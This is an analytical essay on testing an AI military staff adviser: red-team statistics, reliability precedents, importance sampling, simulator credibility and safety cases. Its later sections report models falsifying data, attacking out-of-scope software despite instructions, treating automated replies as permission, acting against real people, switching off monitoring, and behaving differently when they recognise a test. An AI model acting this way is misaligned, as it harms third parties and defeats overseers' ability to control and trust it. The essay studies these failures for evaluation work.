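A red team that attacks the staff adviser and fails has also produced a clean run. The run's value depends on how well the attack separates faulty models from acceptable ones, which Kaur calls discrimination. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable, so it multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed list of prompts that causes harm in 0.1 per cent of trials would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same.

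Suppose the team breaks 85 per cent of acceptable models as well. This could happen if it forged every report that the staff adviser reads, since even a sound adviser would then give bad recommendations. A failed attack would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failed attacks by only 7.6. According to the figures beneath Kaur's caption, five attacks that discriminate well provide about five times as many bits as five that discriminate poorly, although the caption puts the gap at two orders of magnitude.

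Both teams have an attack success rate of 90 per cent, so this usual measure of a red team does not show the difference between them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike things or rely on poor measurements. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10 per cent if the team tries it once on each target, but 65 per cent if it tries ten times on each target and counts one or more successes as a success.

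Skilled attackers also adapt. If an expert sends the staff adviser a hundred false reports over a week, writing each one in response to its last answer, the attempts depend on one another. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, and says that counting each attempt separately is the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. A second trial needs a different attacker, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over from the first. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, five campaigns in which the attacker fails are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. A few campaigns can therefore reassure the ministry only if it knows how often such a campaign finds a fault when one exists.

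To find out, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The developer could train one version of the staff adviser to rank a naval deployment first whenever a radio message is garbled, and have several red teams attack it without knowing which version they had been given. Suppose they find the fault in 18 of 20 campaigns. The detection rate is about 90 per cent, though with so few campaigns it could be as low as 72 per cent. If the teams also report the fault in 10 per cent of acceptable versions, a campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine at the first detection rate, but only by about three at the second. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate.

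The scorers are worth checking in the same way. If they notice only 80 per cent of harmful recommendations, the testers need 7,500 clean games to support the limit, because a fifth of the failures would have been scored as successes. The testers can estimate the share that scorers notice by mixing known harmful recommendations into the transcripts.

A positive control can still mislead, because a fault deliberately trained into a model may be cruder and easier to find than one that arose by accident. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it is a worse problem. If the reference model shows its fault openly and the staff adviser hides the same fault, the detection rate from the control is too high and the clean campaign is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The ministry also needs the false alarm rate, which is harder to measure because it requires a model known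 to be acceptable. Where nobody can supply one, Kaur recommends using a cautious upper limit for the rate instead.

### Sixty crises in a hundred versions

Six thousand games are a lot to write, and testers will be tempted to write 60 crises and have software produce 100 versions of each, with different ship names and weather. An adviser that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too, so the hundredth version adds little. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics, the design effect. For groups of *m* related trials with a correlation of *ρ* within each group:

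effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

A correlation of 0 means versions of the same crisis are no more alike in their results than any other games, and a correlation of 1 means they all turn out the same way.

| Correlation between versions of one crisis | Effective trials out of 6,000 | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
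| 0.1 | 550 | 1 in 180 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 20 |

Kaur acknowledges that the correction is approximate. Under a fuller, beta-binomial model, which gives each crisis its own failure rate, the overall rate could still be about 1 in 460 at a correlation of 0.1. On either calculation, the clean run no longer supports the limit. Testers with a fixed number of games should use them on more crises, with fewer versions of each. At the same correlation, 600 crises in ten versions each give about 3,200 effective trials. The crises should also come from several authors, since one person's 600 crises may all involve the same kind of misunderstanding.

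Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. They can instead check whether versions of one crisis receive similar scores on a measure that varies from game to game, such as how forceful the first-ranked option is. This is only a rough guide to how failures would cluster.

Kaur gives an example of how easily published results can obscure what is being counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were bad. The figures support an estimate of between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of prompts. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can work out the rate per response from what the company published.

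Independence is always an assumption, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers when it is reasonable, such as when a system resets between rare demands. Starting each of the staff adviser's games with an empty memory makes the assumption more reasonable in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that wrongly assuming independence can make an assessment dangerously optimistic. They also found cases in which a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with some. This can happen because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in long bursts, whereas after a clean run the first burst may be yet to come.

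### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

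Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. For one experimental program, the trend after six bugs suggested that the developers would reach the target failure rate after removing 23, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the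 difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported crashes are more common than deaths, so a developer could show that its cars match the human crash rate with 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the fleet could drive in about a month.

The staff adviser is much easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli noted one exception to their pessimism, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. They calculated that a computer with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, whereas one with one input a day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The staff consults the adviser only 2,000 times a year, so 60,000 consultations represent 30 years of use. At a minute each, one machine could run them in six weeks.

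Butler and Finelli warned, however, that testers also have to judge whether each output is correct. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of 60,000 recommendations would need 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The ministry will probably use software for most of the scoring, and will then need a positive control for that software too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a rule that is easier to remember. If someone knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again before it fails. More generally, after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). If we count consultations instead of hours for the staff adviser,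 6,000 clean trials give a 75 per cent chance of getting through the next 2,000 consultations, a year's work, without a harmful recommendation. The remaining one-in-four chance of failure is consistent with the limit, which allows the model an average of one harmful recommendation a year on the assumption that the reviewers will catch it, but it may surprise a minister who has just heard the words "95 per cent confidence".

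They also explained why severe tests are less informative for software than for bridges. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will almost certainly carry the normal one. Software fails because of particular, often obscure, combinations of events, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. They therefore considered software stress testing mainly "an aid in debugging". An adviser that handles forged reports and a one-hour deadline may still misread an ordinary weather warning, so a clean stress test can't replace the 6,000 ordinary games.

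A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without trouble. If the developer changes the staff adviser after 5,000 clean games and one failure, those games are evidence about a version that nobody will deploy. The developer would need a separate argument to count any of them as evidence about the new version.

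Engineers have mostly responded by demanding less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that no safety case should assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more protection must get it from separate safety systems. The ministry similarly divided its limit between the model and the reviewers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, the most demanding level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

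### What the ministry may know beforehand

The calculations so far have mostly started from ignorance or even odds, but a ministry may have good reason to start from a different prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that prior knowledge can legitimately count, but showed that meeting a very strict requirement takes a lot of it. In their example, someone who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must believe nearly that much before testing begins.

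A developer's record is a weak basis for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all *n* projects that used it, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 8 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

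Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor include prior knowledge without claiming more than she has. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify all of those, so analysts often pick a convenient curve, and after a clean run the result may depend heavily on its shape. With the conservative method, the assessor might state only that she is 80 per cent confident that the adviser fails in no more than 1 game in 20,000. Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the adviser after the test.

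In the least favourable case for a clean run, the adviser fails in exactly 1 game in 20,000 if the assessor is right, which is the worst rate that fits her statement. If she is wrong, it fails slightly more often than 1 game in 2,000, which is over the limit but as hard as possible to catch. The calculation is then the same as Kaur's, with a safe model that fails a tenth as often as the unsafe one. The developer's design goal replaces Kaur's 50 per cent reduction, and the developer has to give evidence for that goal.

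| Confidence before the games that the adviser fails in at most 1 in 20,000 | Clean games needed for 95% confidence that it meets the limit of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11,400 |
| 50% | 6,500 |
| 80% | 3,500 |
| 90% | 1,700 |
| 95% | None |

Here "confidence" does mean the probability that the claim is true. The last row calls for caution, because an assessor who starts out that sure has reached her conclusion without any evidence from the games.

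Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor of automated cars might find such confidence in a simple safety subsystem, for example one that stops the car. Many cars have one, and it may not depend on machine learning. Engineers can verify it by established methods and find out how many similar subsystems, verified the same way, later turned out to have faults. Simulated driving without failures can add to that confidence. But if the staff adviser's early games contribute to the starting figure in the table, the testers must not count them again among the clean games.

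The case for high initial confidence in the staff adviser is weaker. Ordinary software could block requests from outside its operating context, and engineers could verify that software thoroughly. But the software would not stop a harmful recommendation about a fishing fleet, because the adviser is meant to handle such cases. Until there is a record of how similar language models performed in similar work, the ministry would find it hard to justify a starting confidence above 50 per cent, and it will need at least 6,500 games.

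The method is much harsher after a failure, and it then also needs an assumption about the lowest failure rate the technology could achieve. Suppose the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the adviser meets the limit, and the adviser plays 10,000 games. If all are clean, her confidence rises to 99.7 per cent. If one goes wrong and the lowest possible rate is one in a million, her confidence falls to 54 per cent, because an adviser that good would hardly ever fail in 10,000 games. If the lowest possible rate is 1 in 100,000, her confidence rises to 91 per cent despite the failure. Nobody can measure such low rates with 10,000 games, so after a failure the assessor should report her confidence for several assumed values of the lowest rate.

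Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to override an automated car. The monitor can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. They show that if the log records only "failure" without distinguishing the two, even an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The staff adviser's testers should therefore log each harmful recommendation under one of the failure types they defined before the games. Reviewers may catch an obvious call for force far more often than a missing option, so a single count of harmful recommendations could hide the ones reviewers are most likely to miss.

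## Carrying simulated results over to real use

Suppose the staff adviser completes its 6,500 clean games and the ministry trusts the scorers. The ministry then has good evidence of how often the adviser fails in games, but its claim is about how the adviser behaves when officers use it at work. To support that claim, the ministry needs a linking assumption, a stated reason for believing that behaviour in the simulation predicts behaviour in use.

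For the staff adviser, the assumption might be that harmful recommendations are as common in real consultations as in the games, after testers correct for the mix of crises. The grounds would be that the reports, deadlines and instructions are alike, and that the adviser behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. A reviewer can challenge each part. If the games contain too many ultimatums, testers can correct for that with arithmetic. If the simulated reports look nothing like real ones, the ministry needs a better simulator. If the adviser behaves well only when it recognises a test, neither remedy is enough.

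### Weighting each failure by how common its crisis is

Importance sampling uses the results of a search for failures to estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary work. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, then count each failure in proportion to how common its situation is in real use.

Sort consultations into types, such as ultimatums, collisions and weather warnings. For each type *i*, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be its share of real consultations, *s<sub>i</sub>* its share of simulated ones, and *f<sub>i</sub>* the adviser's failure rate. Adding up all the types gives the failure rate in real use:

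real rate = Σ *r<sub>i</sub>* × *f<sub>i</sub>* = Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* × *f<sub>i</sub>*) × (*r<sub>i</sub>* / *s<sub>i</sub>*)

The second expression is the first multiplied and divided by *s<sub>i</sub>*. Its first bracket is the share of all simulated consultations that belong to type *i* and go wrong, which testers can count. Its second bracket is the weight each of those failures should carry.

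Suppose the testers run 1,000 simulated consultations, half of them ultimatums. The adviser fails in 30 per cent of the ultimatums and nowhere else, which makes 150 failures. The raw failure rate is 15 per cent, or 300 times the limit of 1 in 2,000. If ultimatums make up 1 in 1,000 real consultations, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 150 failures then count as 0.3 of a failure per 1,000 consultations, or 3 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

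| Ultimatums among real consultations | Number in a year | Failure rate in real use | Against the limit of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 in 10,000 | Within it |
| 1 in 600 | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | Exactly at it |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 3 in 1,000 | Six times over |

The same 150 failures support approval in the first row and rejection in the last. The games cannot show which row applies, because the testers decided how many ultimatums to include. The ministry has to find the frequency of ultimatums in its own records, and a short record leaves too much uncertainty. If last year's 2,000 consultations included two ultimatums, the true average could be as high as 6.3 a year at 95 per cent confidence, which would put the failure rate at nearly twice the limit. Ten years of records with 20 ultimatums would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is within the limit,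 at most about 1 in 2,300, provided that the 30 per cent figure is accurate.

Relying on old records also means assuming that the future will be similar. A rival who learns that the adviser handles ultimatums badly has a reason to send more of them. The adviser can also affect how often ultimatums arrive, since a staff that follows forceful advice may receive more of them in return.

The claim that the adviser fails "nowhere else" needs even more evidence than the claim about ultimatums. The adviser had no failures in the other 500 simulated consultations, but by the rule of three its failure rate there could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Consultations without ultimatums make up nearly all real work, so they alone could put the adviser at about 12 times its limit. If ultimatums already account for 3 of the 5 failures allowed per 10,000 consultations, the testers need about 15,000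 ordinary consultations without a failure to show that the rest cause no more than the remaining two.

Weights can also be very large. Suppose weather warnings are 1 per cent of the simulated consultations and 30 per cent of the real ones. A single failure on a weather warning would then add three percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is 60 times the limit. The testers would have to simulate many more weather warnings to find out whether the failure was a fluke. If they had simulated none, weighting could not correct for the omission.

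### Radar tracks and recorded traffic

Aviation engineers have the frequency data that the ministry lacks. ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace the system airliners already carried. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar records to build encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft approach each other and how often each kind of approach occurs. They could then simulate huge numbers of encounters in realistic proportions and compare how many ended in a near mid-air collision with and without the system. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

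Randomly simulated encounters rarely end in a near collision, so engineers learn little from them about why a collision avoidance system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee et al., 2015) describes a program that searches for sequences of events that bring two simulated aircraft together, and scores sequences higher when they are more likely under a statistical model. A near collision that required both pilots to do something extraordinary would score poorly. The search gives engineers the most plausible failures to study, but to estimate how often failures occur, they still need encounters sampled in realistic proportions.

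Feng and colleagues combined the search for crashes with an estimate of their frequency in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. In their simulation, the cars around the automated vehicle mostly drive as people do in recordings of real traffic. When a crash is possible, some of them make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The researchers knew how likely each manoeuvre was in ordinary traffic, so they could weight each resulting crash accordingly. "Dense" refers to the training of the hostile cars, which left out the long stretches when nothing dangerous could happen. The researchers also tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks among simulated traffic. They reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The estimate still depends on the traffic recordings, so the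 weights are wrong if drivers behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

A ministry can use the same method but can't get the same precision. A few variables, such as speed, heading and altitude, describe most of an aircraft encounter, and radar has recorded a huge number of encounters. Importance sampling gets harder as the number of variables grows, a problem that *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) addresses for automated vehicles. A crisis written in free text has far more variables, and there are few past crises to count.

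### Replaying real work

OpenAI has tried a more direct way to match the frequencies of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers take past conversations with users, remove the old model's reply and have a new model write one. Requests that were common in use are therefore common in the test, and nobody has to estimate how to weight them.

OpenAI checked the method by recording predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. For behaviours whose real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. A test built from deliberately challenging prompts was right 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. This is some of the best evidence so far that simulated results about a language model can carry over to real use. However,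 it concerns the direction of a change, whereas the ministry's limit is an absolute rate.

The method is hardest to apply when a model uses tools, because the simulation has to generate what the files, programs and websites would have returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 54,218 of the company's own past coding tasks, with another language model generating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as switching off a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking, in 34 replays with Astra and 73 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; random guessing would give 50 per cent.

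OpenAI treats these figures mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers do different work. In each replay, the tested model also writes only the last turn of a conversation that an earlier model had conducted, so the replays can't show whether it would gradually lead a user towards a bad decision.

The ministry could test the staff adviser by replaying requests for options that officers made to human colleagues long before the adviser existed. At the present pace, ten years of files would hold 20,000 requests, covering ordinary work in its real proportions. Only about 20 would involve ultimatums, so the testers would still need games for those and would weight the results by how often ultimatums appear in the archive. Someone must also check that the files record only what the staff knew at the time, because later corrections would make the adviser's job easier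 than theirs was.

### Whether the simulator is good enough

Weighting corrects the mix of situations, but each simulated ultimatum must still resemble a real one. Engineers use "credibility" to mean the grounds for trusting a simulation for a particular decision.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, followed the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers assessed the possible damage with a model based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. NASA published the standard in 2008 and issued its second revision in 2024. Under the standard, a team grades its simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors and reports the grades to the person who will rely on the results. Some of the factors apply to a wargame with little change.

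| Factor | Question | A check on the staff adviser's games |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the software do what its designers intended? | Work out a sample of rulings by hand and compare |
| Validation | Do the results match reality closely enough for this use? | Mix simulated reports with archived ones and have officers pick out the real ones |
| Input pedigree | Where did the input figures come from? | Trace the frequency of ultimatums to dated records |
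| Robustness | Do small changes alter the result? | Cut the one-hour deadline to 50 minutes |
| History of use | How well has the simulation done before? | Compare earlier games with crises that followed |

In 2022 the United Nations published guidelines for validating automated driving that combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars in service. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests has to show that its simulator is credible, partly by comparing simulated results with physical ones. European Union rules from the same year require a credibility assessment from manufacturers that use simulation to get a fully automated vehicle approved. The UN's vehicle regulators set mid-2026 as their target for binding worldwide rules, so a manufacturer should check which text now applies.

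These rules assume that somebody can repeat a simulated test physically. A carmaker can repeat a sample of its simulated braking tests on a track, but a ministry cannot stage a naval crisis to check whether its games were accurate. The ministry can still list how its games differ from reality and say in which direction each difference probably biases the result.

AISI published a list of this kind with its test of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Success was more likely because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that the models could have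 done better with a larger budget or a person guiding them. The network was also small and had no old, neglected systems. Their absence could matter either way, because such systems make a real network more confusing but often easier to attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result shows that these models can defeat these defences when nobody is actively defending the network, but the 100 per cent success rate applies only to that network and its router.

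### Human players and simulated ones

A simulated wargame can be checked by having people play the same game, much as a driving simulation can be checked on a test track. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first move, each team advised the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese sailors, and the team planned the American response. Lamparth and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate whole teams in the same game, playing 80 games for each version of the set-up.

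The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 13 actions, and GPT-4 on eight. Both models are now very old, so these counts are not evidence about current ones. The counts also overstate the agreement, because the test could miss a substantial difference between a model and the experts. With 21 human teams, the estimated rate for an action that half of them choose has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

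The models also behaved oddly in ways the averages didn't show. Lamparth and colleagues told them that some teams consisted of strict pacifists and others of aggressive sociopaths, but this did not significantly change the models' choices. Simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required discussion. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives.

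The comparison is most useful for showing which conclusions carry over from the models to the experts. China's reaction to the misfire affected the choices of the experts and both models. The weapon's stated accuracy also affected both models' choices, but its apparent effect on the experts was too weak to distinguish from chance. A study using only models would have reported an effect of accuracy that the human games could not confirm.

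The simulated people around the staff adviser have to resemble real people, though the adviser itself does not. If the testers use language models to play the reviewing officers, and those officers agree with everything, the testers cannot learn from the games how many harmful recommendations real officers would miss. Before relying on simulated officers, the testers should check that the simulated officers miss about as many harmful recommendations as real ones do.

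### When the model recognises the test

A faithful simulator and correct weights do not help if the adviser behaves differently because it detects it is in a game. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it treats the situation as a possible test.

| What the model was doing | Model | Runs with signs of evaluation awareness |
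|---|---|---|
| Real coding work at OpenAI | Several earlier models | 0.76% |
| Replays of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replays of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

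All of these figures come from OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. The trend is also unfavourable, since OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

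A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In replays where neither model voiced suspicion of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that voiced suspicion does not fully explain the difference, but it cannot rule out an effect of unvoiced suspicion.

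Suppose the staff adviser recognises half of its games as tests and never fails in those. If it plays 6,000 games without failing, only 3,000 of them could have revealed a failure, so the highest failure rate the results don't rule out doubles to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises nine games in ten, only 600 games could have revealed a failure, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 200.

The games provide even less evidence about real use if the adviser mainly recognises the dangerous ones as tests. An ultimatum with a forged report and a one-hour deadline looks more like a test than a weather warning does. If the adviser recognised every ultimatum as a test and nothing else, its overall rate of awareness might look low, yet no ultimatum in the games would be evidence of how it handles a real one. OpenAI's results suggest this pattern, since Astra reasoned about how it would be graded much more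 often in a test with a planted temptation than in replays of ordinary work.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make its failures misleading. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The staff adviser might recommend sending warships because it has correctly inferred that the ships aren't real. A developer could then argue that the failure would never happen in a real crisis.

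That argument works only if the adviser can always tell a real crisis from an exercise. In OpenAI's real coding work, models showed signs of thinking they were being tested in 0.76 per cent of tasks. If the staff adviser mistook the same share of real consultations for exercises, and gave harmful advice in 30 per cent of those, it would fail about once in 440 consultations. That rate is more than four times its limit, even if the adviser never failed in a crisis it took to be real.

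Testers can check whether the adviser behaves differently in tests by running each crisis in two versions, one labelled as an exercise and one with every sign of an exercise removed. If the adviser recommends the deployment in 10 per cent of the labelled games and 30 per cent of the others, its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is in an exercise, and the labelled games should not count towards the safety case. If the rates are the same, the adviser may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Removing every sign is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

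### Which system the rate describes

A single percentage from a simulation can depend on many conditions, as in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything that Astra's tools returned, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

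AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that are meant to block this kind of activity. The 29.2 per cent is therefore a rate for the model alone, whereas customers use it with the classifiers on. Testing without them was reasonable, because a developer needs to know how much its safeguards have to stop. But nobody can work out the rate for the complete product without knowing what share of attacks the classifiers miss. If they missed one in twenty, the rate in these simulations would fall to about 1.5 per cent, though it would be higher if Astra tried another route after the first block.

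The instructions mattered even more. OpenAI's system card reports out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate, 12 per cent, is well below the 29.2 per cent that AISI reported 25 days later, so the two evaluations probably used different model versions, settings or scoring. Anyone quoting either figure should find out which.

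The simulated user was also part of the system. Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real customer might have refused permission. The tests also staged an unusual situation, with a hard task, earlier failed attempts and an apparently accidental connection. Estimating a rate for ordinary use from this result would require knowing how often customers create that situation, just as the ministry has to know how often it receives an ultimatum.

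AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real networks. AISI had reason to doubt that models always judge this correctly. In July 2026, its own test set-up left agents connected to the live internet, where AISI found that they took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, some of it against real people. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, two from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from Astra. AISI could not establish how far the model in the most serious case had recognised that its targets were real, according to the technical paper that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The incident confirms that language models can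 take unsanctioned action outside a simulation, but it doesn't show how often Astra would.

Another simulation gave a very different result for the same model. OpenAI set Astra extremely hard security problems and planted a tempting shortcut through infrastructure that was off limits. With its safeguards off, Astra never attacked that infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort. A developer who had run only this test would have missed the serious failure that appeared in AISI's. OpenAI warns that its test covered two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. If results do not carry over from one simulation to another, a developer needs a strong reason to think that either result will carry over to real use.

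The staff adviser's testers already record the model version and the prompt. With every rate they report, they should also state which safeguards were on, who or what played the officers, and the share of real consultations that the simulated ones represent. The ministry's limit of 1 in 2,000 applies to the adviser as the staff will use it. If the software that blocks requests from outside the operating context will be on in the crisis room, the testers should also turn it on in the games that count towards the limit, and report games without it separately.

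## Building the safety case around the evidence

The ministry's evidence about the repaired staff adviser now includes 6,500 clean games, red-team reports and replays of archived requests. A safety case also needs an explanation of why this evidence supports the claim that the staff will act on a harmful recommendation in no more than 1 in 20,000 consultations. The games cover only part of that claim, so much of the support has to come from how the ministry designs and runs the system.

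### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation, and *Combining software evidence* (2005) gives an example of each main symbol. A goal is a claim, such as "System can tolerate single component failures". A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, for example by eliminating every hazard in turn. A solution points to a piece of evidence, such as the fault tree for one hazard. Context specifies what the terms refer to, such as the list of hazards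 that engineers have identified. An undeveloped goal is a claim that still needs support, and marking it shows readers where the case is unfinished.

The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily leave out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal structuring notation and claim trees* describes it as the link between the evidence and the claim, made up of strategies, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI cyber risks because it omits this link. The template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without any explanation of why that evidence is relevant or sufficient.

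A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the case, and it can apply at any level of the tree. A harmful recommendation in an exercise would count against the claim about the staff adviser. A scorer who overlooks a fifth of harmful recommendations would weaken the evidence. If the adviser recognised the games as exercises, the evidence could be accurate but not support a claim about real crises.

### A safety case for the staff adviser

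The top claim is that the adviser, within its stated operating context, meets the ministry's limit of 1 in 20,000. The strategy is to set limits on how often the model makes a harmful recommendation and how often the reviewers miss one, and then to argue that the conditions those limits depend on will last.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What the wargames contribute |
|---|---|---|
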